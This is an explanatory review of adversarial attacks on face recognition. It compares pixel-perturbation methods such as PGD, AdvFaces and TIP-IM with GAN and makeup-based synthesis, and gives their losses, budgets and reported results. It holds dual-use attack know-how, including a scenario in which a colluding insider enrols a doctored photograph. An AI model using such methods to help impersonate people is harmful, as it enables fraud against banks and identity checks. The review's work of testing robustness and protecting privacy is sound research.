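# Perturbation or synthesis in generative adversarial attacks on face recognition

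## How face recognition decides, and the two ways to attack it

Face recognition automatically compares face images to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, banks to open accounts remotely and airports to check identity. The model that compares the images, called a recogniser, turns each one into a vector and measures how similar the vectors are. An adversarial attack gives the recogniser an image that has been altered or constructed to make it decide wrongly. Attackers can use generative models, which are neural networks that produce images, in two ways. A perturbation attack adds a small, bounded change to the pixels of an existing photograph, called the source image. A synthesis attack uses a generative model to produce some or all of the pixels of the face itself.

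### From photograph to decision

Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe a pipeline of detection, alignment, feature extraction and matching. A detector finds the face and draws a box round it. Alignment then shifts, scales and rotates the crop so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in standard positions. The survey reports that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a recogniser from Google, from 98.87% to 99.63%. An attacker must also account for alignment, because any change to the photograph goes through cropping and resizing before it reaches the network.

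The network converts the aligned crop into an embedding, a vector that represents the face in all later steps. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) locates five facial points, cuts a crop of 112 by 112 pixels and reduces it to an embedding of 512 numbers. It scales every embedding to the same length, so only the direction carries information. During training, the network learns to sort photographs by person, and each person in the training set has a reference direction that acts as a centre for their photographs. Ordinary training would score a photograph by $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between its embedding and its own person's centre. ArcFace instead uses $\cos(\theta + m)$, with a margin $m$ of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). A photograph must then lie well inside its own person's cluster to score highly, which opens gaps between the clusters. After training, ArcFace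 discards the sorting layer and keeps the part that computes embeddings, which can be used to compare people who never appeared in the training data.

For two embeddings $u$ and $v$ of length 1, the usual measure of likeness is the cosine similarity:

$$s(u,v) = u \cdot v = \cos\theta$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If it exceeds a threshold, the recogniser classifies the two images as the same person. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) uses the squared distance between unit-length embeddings, which is related to cosine similarity by $\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\,u \cdot v$. Its illustrative distance threshold of 1.1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.45.

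The threshold comes from a tolerance for error. Take a large set $P_{\text{diff}}$ of unaltered image pairs that show different people. Written for similarities, Schroff and colleagues' definition of the false acceptance rate (FAR) at threshold $\tau$ is the share of those pairs that the recogniser wrongly accepts:

$$\text{FAR}(\tau) = \frac{|\{(i,j) \in P_{\text{diff}} : s(i,j) \ge \tau\}|}{|P_{\text{diff}}|}$$

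An operator chooses a tolerable false acceptance rate (FAR) and sets the threshold that produces it. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026), which calls this the false match rate, points out that earlier impersonation research mostly used a rate of one in 1,000, while the US standards institute NIST reports one-to-one verification at one in a million. The stricter setting needs a higher threshold and turns away more genuine users. An attack's success rate therefore means little without the FAR at which it was measured, and an error in setting the threshold makes the reported success rate wrong too.

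### Evasion and impersonation

Suppose a recogniser has a threshold of 0.40 and holds one enrolled photograph each of Anna and Boris. Anna presents a new photograph of herself, first unaltered and then in two attacked versions. The similarities below are invented.

| Image presented | Enrolled image | Similarity | Angle | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, unaltered | Anna | 0.68 | 47° | Same person |
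| Anna, after an evasion attack | Anna | 0.31 | 72° | Different people |
| Anna, unaltered | Boris | 0.08 | 85° | Different people |
| Anna, after an impersonation attack | Boris | 0.46 | 63° | Same person |

Evasion stops a person being matched with their own enrolled image. Impersonation makes one person's image match another person, the target identity. Evasion is usually easier because it can move the embedding in any direction away from the person's enrolled embedding, whereas impersonation has to move it towards the target's. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, give much the same reason for ranking untargeted attacks as easier than targeted ones.

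Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and evasion easier. If the operator raises it to 0.50, the impersonation in the last row fails, but an evasion attack only needs to lower Anna's similarity to herself to 0.49. An impersonation also doesn't have to hide the source person. An image that scored 0.46 against Boris and 0.52 against Anna would match both at the original threshold.

Terms vary between papers. Vakhshiteh and colleagues call evasion "dodging", and Kilany and Mahfouz call it "obfuscation". Both surveys use "evasion" more broadly, for any attack on a trained model, as opposed to one that corrupts the training data.

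Robustness testers and impostors need different things from these attacks. Testers want to know how a recogniser fails before somebody else finds out. Kilany and Mahfouz describe the usual follow-up, adversarial training, in which developers retrain the model on the attacked images. They add that the retrained model often remains vulnerable to other kinds of attack, so testers have good reason to try more than one design. Impostors want a false match with an enrolled person, often at a strict threshold and on a system whose workings they cannot inspect.

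People who want to keep their photographs out of face search need evasion that works against recognisers they may never identify. Most will also want friends to still recognise them in the pictures. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that researchers have studied adversarial makeup mainly for impersonation, although it can equally serve privacy. Papers may therefore describe the same technique as either a threat or a protection.

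### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the recogniser's architecture and parameters and can use them to compute its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise or lower the similarity. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and commonly computes the attack on a surrogate model, a recogniser they can inspect. They then rely on transferability, the extent to which an attack made on one recogniser also works on another.

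*Adv-TGD* (2026), a face impersonation attack that uses a text-guided diffusion model, follows this arrangement. It uses the gradients of three surrogates for optimisation and is evaluated on a separate recogniser that the attacker cannot access. Such an experiment is white-box while the image is being made and black-box when the result is scored, so the label in a paper's abstract can mislead readers who don't check which stage it describes.

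Some black-box attacks also use feedback from the attacked system. Kim and colleagues distinguish attackers who receive only similarity scores for the images they submit from attackers who receive the embeddings, which is a much stronger form of access. Kilany and Mahfouz add a "semi-white-box" case, in which the attacker needs the recogniser only while training a generative model.

### Two kinds of image generator

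Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks with opposed training goals. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Training alternates between improving $D$ at telling real images from generated ones and improving $G$ at producing images that $D$ gets wrong:

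$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

In the ideal case, the generated images follow the same distribution as the training images, and $D$ outputs ½ for every image. The numbers in $z$ are the latent code, a compact description from which $G$ produces an image. An attacker can leave a trained face generator unchanged and search for a code that produces a face with the similarity they want. "Adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" refers to the contest between $G$ and $D$, not to attacks on a recogniser.

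A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, start from a fixed process that gradually buries a training image $x_0$ in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, and after the 1,000 steps used in the original version, almost nothing of the image remains. A network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise, adding a little fresh noise at every step except the last. In the original version, the intermediate images are as large as the final one, but many later models run the same process on a compact latent code. A diffusion model gives an attacker more places to intervene than a GAN,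 because the attacker can start from a partly noised photograph or steer any of the steps.

### One network, trained two ways

The choice between adding a change and producing a new image predates most of the face literature. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network $g$ to turn any input $x$ into an attack on a fixed classifier $f$. They attacked classifiers of digits and everyday objects, so the results say nothing direct about faces, but the paper sets out both designs within one framework. Training minimises a sum over the training images:

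$$\sum_{x} \beta\,L_X(g(x), x) + L_Y(f(g(x)), f(x))$$

The term $L_X$ penalises departure from the original image, and $L_Y$ penalises any output of $f$ other than the one the attacker wants. In Baluja and Fischer's experiments, the attacker wants the classifier's original output with the target class moved to the top and the other classes kept in order. For a recogniser, the natural counterpart of $L_Y$ is a term based on the cosine similarity between two embeddings. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between fidelity and success. When Baluja and Fischer lowered it from 0.010 to 0.001 for one digit attack, average success rose from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the digits became visibly less faithful to the originals.

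The perturbation version, P-ATN, has the form

$$g(x) = \tanh(x + \mathcal{G}(x))$$

The network $\mathcal{G}$ outputs only a change, and the tanh function keeps the resulting pixel values within the valid range. The other version is the adversarial autoencoder, or AAE. It passes the image through a network that has to reproduce all of it:

$$g(x) = \mathcal{G}(x)$$

Here too, a final tanh keeps the pixel values valid. The original image reaches the output only through the network, so the network has to generate the whole new image, including the parts that should stay the same.

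Baluja and Fischer trained one small architecture both as a P-ATN, which adds a perturbation to the image, and as an AAE, which re-encodes the image. They attacked an object classifier, Inception ResNet v2, and tested each version on 1,000 images. The P-ATN produced the chosen wrong label for 66.0% of images when the target was binoculars, 56.5% for a soccer ball, 43.2% for a zebra and 0.2% for a volcano. The AAE reached 83.0%, 92.1%, 88.2% and 88.1% on the same targets. Re-encoding did clearly better, but the evidence is narrow because the comparison used only four target classes, short training runs and one shared set of training settings. A far larger P-ATN reached 85.6% on the zebra and beat some of the AAE networks on other targets, but it also failed completely on the volcano.

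The P-ATNs kept more of the original pixels than the AAE networks did. They concentrated their changes at edges and corners, and often added nearly the same pattern to every photograph. The AAE networks spread their changes across the picture and adapted them to its content, but lost fine detail. Two of the three AAE architectures also tended to leave checkerboard patterns.

Transfer to unseen classifiers was poor at first. Baluja and Fischer's re-encoding network, trained against one digit classifier, succeeded 82.5% of the time on that classifier but only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time on four others. When they trained it against three classifiers together, its success rates on the two unseen ones rose to 34.7% and 64.1%. Adv-TGD uses several surrogates to improve transfer in the same way.

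### Two questions that sort the designs

Some later methods fall between these two forms, and others fall outside both. It is more useful to classify them by which quantity the attacker optimises and which they bound than by the type of generative model, because a GAN can output either a faint layer of noise or a complete face. In the table, $x$ is the source image, $G$ a generative model and $z$ a latent code.

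| Design | Attacked image | Quantity optimised | Quantity bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added pixel noise | $x + \delta$ | The change $\delta$, or the weights of a network that outputs it | Size of $\delta$ |
| Generated local region | $x$ outside a mask, new pixels inside it | The new pixels, or the latent code behind them | Area and position of the mask |
| Edited latent code | $G(z + d)$, where $G(z)$ resembles $x$ | The edit $d$ | Size of $d$ |
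| Re-rendered face | $G(x, c)$, where $c$ is an instruction such as a text or a makeup style | The generator's weights, or $c$ | Often nothing outright; a penalty discourages departure from $x$ |
| Face with no source image | $G(z)$ | $z$, or a network that computes it from an embedding | Only the range of faces that $G$ can produce |

The second question matters most, because any attacked image $x'$ can be written as the source plus a difference, $x + (x' - x)$, so a plus sign in the formula doesn't show which kind of attack it is. P-ATN, for example, has the structure of a perturbation attack, but its training only penalises large changes without capping them. A strict budget, the largest change an attack may make, would need a further step that clips $\mathcal{G}(x)$ to a fixed size.

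An attack can also swap its objective and its bound. Vakhshiteh and colleagues define the basic attack as a search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Many attacks instead fix a limit on the size of the change and shift the similarity score as far as they can within it. Papers on the first kind report how large the changes had to be and papers on the second report how often the attack worked, so neither figure can be substituted for the other.

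Restricting how an attack looks can make it much weaker. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) tests a patch that covers part of the image, against a system that retrieves other pictures of the same person. In the white-box test, mean average precision, which measures how highly the system ranks the correct pictures, fell from 90% to 0.4% with an unrestricted patch and to 5% with a patch that had to look natural. The natural-looking patch did far worse against unknown models. According to the paper, requiring a natural look leaves less room for features that fool one recogniser and also work on others.

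An attack can edit a code without using a GAN or a diffusion model. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes an earlier attack, AT3D, that alters the coefficients of a three-dimensional face model and turns the result into something a person can wear. Worn attacks encounter further obstacles in front of a camera.

Attacks at the far end of the table do not start from a photograph. Kim and colleagues describe networks that reconstruct a face from its embedding, and note that the attacker must already have the embedding, for instance from a data breach. Identity preservation, which is whether people still see the source person in the attacked image, has no meaning for such a face, so it is not a valid measure for comparing this approach with a pixel attack.

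The same caution applies to budgets. A colour crop at ArcFace's input size contains 37,632 pixel values, and a pixel budget might allow each of them to change by a few grey levels out of 255. A latent budget restricts far fewer numbers, but a small step in one of them can shift a hairline or a jaw and change thousands of pixels by large amounts. There is no fixed conversion between the two kinds of budget, so two attacks with "small" budgets of different kinds can be compared only by their finished images, using the similarities that recognisers compute from them and the person whom people see in them.

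## Generating a perturbation to add to a photograph

### The gradient baseline

The simplest perturbation attacks use no generative model. They compute a change for one photograph from the gradient of one recogniser. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, write the repeated step in a form that covers most of them. With a limit on each pixel value, it is:

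$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $L$ is the quantity the attacker minimizes. For evasion, $L$ can be the similarity between the attacked image and the person's own photograph. For impersonation, it can be the distance between the attacked image's embedding and the target's. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then brings any pixel value that differs from the source image by more than $\epsilon$ back within that limit.

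The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from 2014, takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), from 2017, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. A common variant, MI-FGSM, adds momentum, so each step partly follows the direction of earlier steps.

The budget $\epsilon$ limits how far each value in the image can move, but every value can move by the full amount at once. With a budget of 8 grey levels out of 255, a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Yang and colleagues show that changes of 12 or 16 levels can leave artefacts that people notice.

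A gradient describes one recogniser's response to one image. Light and expression differ between photographs of the same person, so the attacker has to compute a new perturbation for each one, with the recogniser or a surrogate loaded. Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019), in *AdvFaces*, measured 11.74 seconds per image for PGD and 0.03 seconds for FGSM. Some privacy tools that optimise each photograph need over 100 seconds on a GPU server, according to Chow, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition*. An attacker can avoid optimising each photograph by training a network that outputs a change for any photograph, or by computing one change that works on all the photographs of a person.

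### AdvFaces trains a network to output the change

The full title of AdvFaces describes it as "adversarial face synthesis", but it is a perturbation attack, close in form to Baluja and Fischer's P-ATN. A generator $G$ receives the source image $x$ and outputs a mask $G(x)$ of the same size. The attacked image is $x + G(x)$, clipped to valid pixel values. During training, a discriminator compares attacked images with real photographs, and a recogniser with fixed weights measures the similarity $F$ between two faces. Deb and colleagues combine three losses:

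$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}} + \lambda_p \mathcal{L}_{\text{perturbation}}$$

The GAN loss trains the generator against a discriminator, which receives $x + G(x)$ instead of a face produced from random numbers. The discriminator examines the picture patch by patch, which discourages local textures that photographs don't have. When Deb and colleagues removed this loss, visible artefacts appeared.

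The identity loss makes the image an attack. For evasion it is the similarity between the source image and its attacked version, and for impersonation it is the shortfall in similarity to a photograph $y$ of the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}} = \mathbb{E}_x[F(x,\,x+G(x))] \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}_x[1 - F(y,\,x+G(x))]$$

Without it, the generator produced images that did not fool the recognisers. For impersonation, the generator must take an image of the target as well as the source. Deb and colleagues trained a separate model for each goal and allowed a larger mask for impersonation.

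The perturbation loss keeps the mask small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{perturbation}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\max(\epsilon,\,\|G(x)\|_2)]$$

The norm $\|G(x)\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. When the norm is below $\epsilon$, the loss is constant and so does not push the mask to shrink further. Above $\epsilon$, the loss grows with the norm. Deb and colleagues call $\epsilon$ the minimum perturbation, but the formula does not enforce a minimum and, like P-ATN's penalty, sets no strict upper limit.

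This norm also limits the total change but not how it is distributed across the image. AdvFaces used $\epsilon = 8$ for impersonation on images of 160 by 160 pixels. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, a mask with that norm could change each of the 76,800 values by about 7 grey levels, or change 64 of them from 0 to 1. The trained generator concentrated its changes on the eyebrows, eyes and nose.

In *AdvFaceGAN*, a later design with the same additive form, Huang (2025) trained a generator for impersonation without penalizing the mask's size or visual effect. The generator learned to replace the source face with the target's. A network that can output any mask can output the difference between two photographs, so this design is a perturbation attack only if the mask is penalized.

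Once training ends, the attacker can discard both the discriminator and the recogniser. The recogniser is used only to compute the identity loss, and what the generator has learned about its weaknesses is now stored in the generator's weights. Perturbing a new photograph requires one pass through $G$, which took 0.01 seconds. Kilany and Mahfouz define this arrangement as "semi-white-box". However, the generator gets no feedback on the new photograph, so it can't correct a mask that fails, whereas PGD can take more steps if the image still matches.

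### The 2019 results

Deb and colleagues trained AdvFaces against FaceNet alone and tested it on five recognisers at a FAR of 0.1%. In 484,514 comparisons, evasion succeeded 99.67% of the time on FaceNet, 97.22% on SphereFace and 64.53% on ArcFace. It reached 82.98% and 60.71% on two commercial recognisers.

Impersonation was much weaker, with success rates of 20% to 24% on all five recognisers. Poor transfer can't explain this, because the rate was only 20.85% even on FaceNet, the recogniser the generator was trained on. PGD, which optimises the perturbation for each image separately, reached 76.79% on FaceNet.

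The paper also claimed a large visual advantage for AdvFaces. On structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images, its evasion images averaged 0.95 and those of PGD 0.29. *FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) tested both attacks again and reported 0.89 for each. The 2019 gap therefore probably came more from the baselines' settings than from any general weakness of gradient methods. For FGSM, the 2019 paper reports raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.08 to make the attack stronger.

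### AdvFaceGAN and the face with two identities

Huang keeps the additive mask and adds a structural-similarity (SSIM) loss that applies only when the SSIM between the source and the attacked image falls below a chosen minimum. SSIM accounts for local brightness, contrast and structure, whereas a norm treats a change the same way wherever it falls in the image. In one ablation, a minimum of 0.92 raised average SSIM from 0.917 to 0.945 and lowered impersonation success against FaceNet from 79.2% to 75.5%.

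The other new term penalises loss of similarity to the source person, because Huang wants one image that matches both people. In the scenario, an employee colluding with an outsider submits a perturbed photograph of the outsider to the staff database. The photograph also matches the employee's existing pictures. The outsider can then stand in front of the camera undisguised and be identified as the employee. The camera captures only the outsider's real face, so checks for masks and replayed video don't help. To prevent this, Huang suggests capturing enrolment photographs live instead of accepting uploads.

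The scenario relies on an administrator approving the picture. Huang argues that the administrator would approve it because of its visual quality, but even a clean-looking picture would still show the outsider instead of the employee. Anyone who compared it with the employee's other photographs might notice, and the paper reports no test with human reviewers.

Adding only the source term lowered average similarity to the target by 2.7 points and raised similarity to the source by 9.1 points. Dual-identity success against FaceNet rose from 30.4% to 42.3%. Against three recognisers not used in training, the finished method, AdvFaceGAN, reached 96.0%, 81.8% and 93.9%. MI-FGSM scored slightly higher on two of the three, with 96.6% and 84.5%, although Huang calls AdvFaceGAN's result the best black-box result. AdvFaceGAN's lead was clearer on three commercial services, where it reached 58% to 68%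 at a FAR of 0.01%. Its failures included pairs that differed in gender or skin tone, so its average success rate depends on how a tester pairs people.

The comparison also favours AdvFaceGAN because it was trained with eight surrogates, while the rival methods used between one and three. Its ordinary impersonation success against one unseen recogniser was 69.5% with one surrogate and 91.4% with four. Using all eight added less than a percentage point, even after longer training. Much of its strength may therefore come from the choice of surrogates, which other attacks could use too.

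According to PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer of the first version said the performance claims lacked rigorous statistical support and the comparisons were superficial. That reviewer also mistakenly called the paper a meta-analysis, so the criticism deserves some caution. Another reviewer asked how Huang had obtained the results for the rival methods and where the attack failed. Later versions added failure cases, timings and the test of different surrogate sets, and both reviewers accepted the fourth version in April 2025.

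Some doubt remains because the main comparison uses only 10 source faces and 100 target faces, and its tables give single percentages without error ranges. Two of the tables also conflict. Against the same recogniser, one gives AdvFaces 95.6% and TIP-IM 89.1%, while the other swaps the two figures.

Even the lower figure for AdvFaces is far above the 20% to 24% that Deb and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Deb and colleagues gave the generator one photograph of the target and matched the result against another. Huang's definitions use the same symbol for the target face in both steps, which suggests an easier test where the result was matched against the same photograph the generator had seen.

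The speed advantage is also limited. Huang measured 0.25 seconds per image for AdvFaceGAN and 0.16 for MI-FGSM, and AdvFaceGAN first needed about five and a half days of training. TIP-IM took 9.83 seconds per image, so AdvFaceGAN saves time over it only after about 50,000 photographs.

### TIP-IM optimises each photograph for privacy

Yang and colleagues designed TIP-IM, the targeted identity-protection iterative method, for people who post photographs and want face search to misidentify them. It uses the gradient step given above on each photograph, with momentum, and minimises a difference between two distances:

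$$L_{\text{iden}} = D(x', x^t) - D(x', x)$$

$D$ is the squared distance between two embeddings, $x'$ is the protected photograph, $x$ is the original, and $x^t$ is a photograph of a target identity. TIP-IM therefore evades recognition by impersonating a target. Yang and colleagues chose this approach because plain evasion can shift the match to an arbitrary stranger, whose privacy then suffers. They propose that a service provider supply the targets, using either faces of people who have consented or faces that belong to nobody. The method can use any of several targets, which makes the optimisation easier.

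The user can't see the database that a search engine will use, so TIP-IM uses the original photograph in place of the user's other pictures, and collected photographs of the targets in place of any pictures of them in the database. This works to the extent that different photographs of the same person have similar embeddings.

Because a pixel limit alone left visible artefacts, TIP-IM adds a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy. The penalty maps a batch of protected photographs and a batch of real ones into a feature space and measures the distance between the two averages. A texture that all the masks share would raise it. Since the penalty compares batches, it can't guarantee that any particular photograph looks natural. *Face Encryption via Frequency-Restricted Identity-Agnostic Attacks* (2023) still includes TIP-IM among the earlier methods it criticises for results that are either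 conspicuously perturbed or changed in appearance.

According to the abstract, the protection rate is above 95% against various recognisers under practical conditions. The introduction gives that figure for white-box systems, so it does not measure protection against an unknown search engine. The method also aims only to make the protected photograph closer to a target's picture than to any picture of the user. The user's own pictures could still rank second, or exceed the threshold of a system that checks one pair at a time.

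### One mask for all of a person's photographs

*OPOM* (2022) defines a mask that a person can reuse. It looks for a single change $\Delta$ that works on every photograph $X_i$ of person $k$:

$$D\big(f(X_i + \Delta),\, f_k\big) > t \ \text{ for all } i, \qquad \|\Delta\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

Here $f$ computes the embedding, $f_k$ is a subspace that represents the person's embeddings and $t$ is the distance threshold. The second condition limits each pixel value as PGD does. The mask has to move the embedding of every photograph out of the region the person's embeddings occupy, which is harder than moving the embedding of one photograph away from its original position.

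Chow and colleagues compute such a mask, called P3-Mask, iteratively. At each step, they average the gradients over a small batch of the person's photographs, update the mask using the sign of the average, and clip it to the budget. Averaging favours changes that help across the batch over those that suit one picture. They then resize the mask to each detected face, so its features should fall on roughly the same parts of the face each time. A further term penalises the mask once SSIM drops by more than a set tolerance.

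Training takes many photographs, such as 89 for the actor Bradley Cooper, one of ten celebrities in the tests. Chow and colleagues also include cropping, rounding and resizing in the optimisation, because they found that OPOM's masks lost their effect after image processing. They chose a pair of surrogate models that make different mistakes. Of the 28 possible pairs, this one gave the best protection, over 20% better than a randomly chosen pair.

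P3-Mask also works as a key. The user subtracts the mask before posting, and a trusted service that holds a copy can add it back and recognise the face normally. However, anyone who obtains the mask can restore every photograph protected with it. The mask is meant to protect pictures in a search engine's database from being matched to an ordinary photograph of the person, so one old unprotected picture in that database may be enough for a match.

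*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) presents FaceCloak, a successor that uses a generative model to work from one photograph instead of many. FaceCloak computes the photograph's ArcFace embedding and uses a face generator to produce eight synthetic portraits from it. It then optimises a mask over those portraits, moving their embeddings towards the most distant face in a reference set and away from the nearest one. FaceCloak uses the synthetic faces only for training. The user posts real photographs with the mask added, so it is still a perturbation attack.

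With ArcFace as the surrogate, FaceCloak prevented a correct first match for 85.4% of photographs, averaged over six recognisers. It kept the person out of the top five matches for 79.3%. Yahn and colleagues compared masks trained on real photographs with masks trained on synthetic ones. Those trained on real photographs did slightly better on the recogniser used in training, and the two kinds did equally well on other recognisers.

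The comparison between FaceCloak and earlier masks is uneven. Yahn and colleagues give their budget as 8 grey levels, in line with earlier work, but allow 32 levels around the eyes, nose and mouth and in areas of fine detail. Without these larger allowances, FaceCloak protected 76.6% of photographs in one dataset. Adding the allowance around the facial features raised this to 85.8%. AdvCloak, an earlier method that uses a GAN to produce personal masks, averages about 79% in its best variant on the same data, so most of FaceCloak's lead over it may come from the larger budget. The figures for the earlier methods also come from their original papers, not from new runs.

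### What the limit guarantees

The methods differ in how often someone has to repeat the computation and in how firmly they limit the change.

| Method | New computation for | Recogniser needed for a new photograph | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD | Each photograph | Yes | Cap on every pixel value |
| TIP-IM | Each photograph | Yes | Cap, plus a penalty on unnatural batches |
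| AdvFaces | One pass through the generator | No | Penalty on the size of the mask |
| AdvFaceGAN | One pass through the generator | No | Penalties on the size of the mask and on low SSIM |
| P3-Mask | Each person | No | Cap, plus a penalty on low SSIM |
| FaceCloak | Each person | No | Cap of 8 grey levels, or 32 in selected areas |

A cap guarantees that no pixel value ends up further from the original than the budget allows, whatever the optimisation does. A penalty only trains the generator to tend towards small masks on the training photographs, so the mask for an unusual new photograph may be larger. A tester who clips a trained generator's output to get a strict bound has to measure the attack's success again.

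Neither kind of limit guarantees a natural texture. Yahn and colleagues observe that noise is much more visible on a smooth area such as a cheek than among fine detail, and a uniform cap limits both areas equally. A larger mask can also introduce another person's features. Deb and colleagues note that their impersonation images may contain features of both the source person and the target.

An attack that stays close to the source photograph can still be undone. The added mask is a small signal on top of an otherwise intact photograph, so a defender who can estimate the mask can subtract it. *FaceGuard* trains a network to do this. Across six attacks, not all of them additive, ArcFace accepted only 34.27% of same-person pairs at a FAR of 0.1%. The network raised that to 77.46%, compared with 99.82% when there was no attack.

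## Generating or editing a face with a GAN

### Images made from scratch

When a GAN generates the whole picture from a latent code, a defender has no added mask to subtract. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) searched a GAN's latent codes for pictures that a classifier gets wrong. Their classifiers classified digits or labelled faces as male or female, so the results don't cover face recognition, but the paper's definitions are still useful for comparing synthesis with perturbation.

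Write $o(x)$ for the label people would give an image and $f(x)$ for the classifier's label. In a perturbation attack, the attacked image $x$ lies close to an image $x_0$ that the classifier gets right:

$$\|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_0) = o(x_0) = o(x) \ne f(x)$$

An "unrestricted" adversarial example only has to satisfy $o(x) \ne f(x)$.

When $\epsilon$ is small, a tester can assume that the correct label has not changed, so nobody needs to check the picture by eye. A picture generated from scratch has no $x_0$, so there is no distance to bound and no known label to carry over.

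Song and colleagues used a generator $g(z, y)$ that takes a class $y$ as well as a latent code $z$ and learns to draw members of that class. To make a picture of class $y_s$ that the classifier labels $y_t$, the search minimises

$$-\log f(y_t \mid g(z,y_s)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid g(z,y_s))$$

The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong label. The middle term penalises codes that stray from a random starting code $z^0$ of $m$ numbers. It is there to produce varied pictures rather than to act as a budget, since without it the search might end at the same picture every time. The last term uses a second classifier $c$, trained alongside the generator, to keep the picture in its intended class.

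None of this ensures that the picture shows the intended class. If the generator draws a 3 so badly that it looks like an 8, and the classifier labels it an 8, the classifier is right and the attack has failed. To establish the true label, five crowd workers therefore labelled each picture, and they could choose "N/A" if it did not look like a legitimate member of any class. The attack succeeded only if the majority chose the intended class. On ordinary handwritten digits, majority votes matched the known label 99.6% of the time, so the procedure was reliable.

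Against an adversarially trained gender classifier, 91.1% of the generated faces succeeded, compared with 20.5% for PGD. Song and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, because PGD had to keep its pixel changes within a small limit. The digit results show the difference more clearly. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to be fooled on at most 5.8% of images by perturbations within a given limit, yet 88.8% of the generated digits fooled it. This did not violate the guarantee, which covered only images close to a known one.

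The same test is harder to apply to face recognition. Most people can say whether a picture shows a 3, but a face made from scratch belongs to nobody, so it has no enrolled photograph to avoid matching. It can still be used for impersonation, but if a recogniser matches it with Boris, human judges would have to confirm that it doesn't look like Boris, because otherwise the match is reasonable. Attacks that need to preserve identity start from a photograph again and use the GAN to repaint part of it or to reproduce and edit all of it.

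### Makeup as partial synthesis

A makeup-transfer network applies the makeup style from a reference photograph to a source face. An attacker can adapt it by adding an identity loss to its training, like the one AdvFaces uses for impersonation. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection*, average this loss over several surrogate models. The other losses train the network to transfer the makeup convincingly. Many results would satisfy those losses about equally well, and the identity loss steers the network towards the ones that move the embedding closer to the target. Lipstick or eye shadow can change a pixel by far more than a typical pixel budget allows, but viewers see the change as makeup. The synthesis is partial because the generator is supposed to leave the shape of the face unchanged.

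Adv-Makeup (2021) adds makeup only around the eyes. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a dedicated module generates the eye shadow. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a blending step that reduces the mismatch between the makeup patch and the surrounding skin, and a training scheme meant to stop the makeup from overfitting to the surrogate models. Leaving most of the photograph untouched helps Adv-Makeup's image similarity scores but gives it little room to change the embedding. Lyu and colleagues also criticise visible jumps in intensity at the patch's edge.

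AMT-GAN, introduced in *Protecting Facial Privacy* (2022), applies makeup to the whole face in the style of any reference photograph. Makeup generators learn partly through cycle consistency, which means that transferring a style and then reversing the transfer should give back the original face. The identity loss disrupts that cycle by adding a signal unrelated to makeup. AMT-GAN includes a regularisation module to reconcile the two objectives. Without the module, the pictures had false shadows, distorted facial structure and makeup in the wrong places. Even with it, a small minority had uneven eye shadow, which the paper attributes to makeup transfer in general.

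The reference photograph causes trouble of its own. If a hand or a shadow covers one cheek, a network may copy that along with the makeup. In 3DAM-GAN, Lyu and colleagues fit a three-dimensional face model to both photographs and unwrap each face into a flat texture map, on which a given position always corresponds to the same part of the face. The network estimates a reliability $M$ between 0 and 1 for each position in the reference and fills the unreliable positions from the mirror image:

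$$\hat{F} = M \otimes F + (1 - M) \otimes F^{\text{flip}}$$

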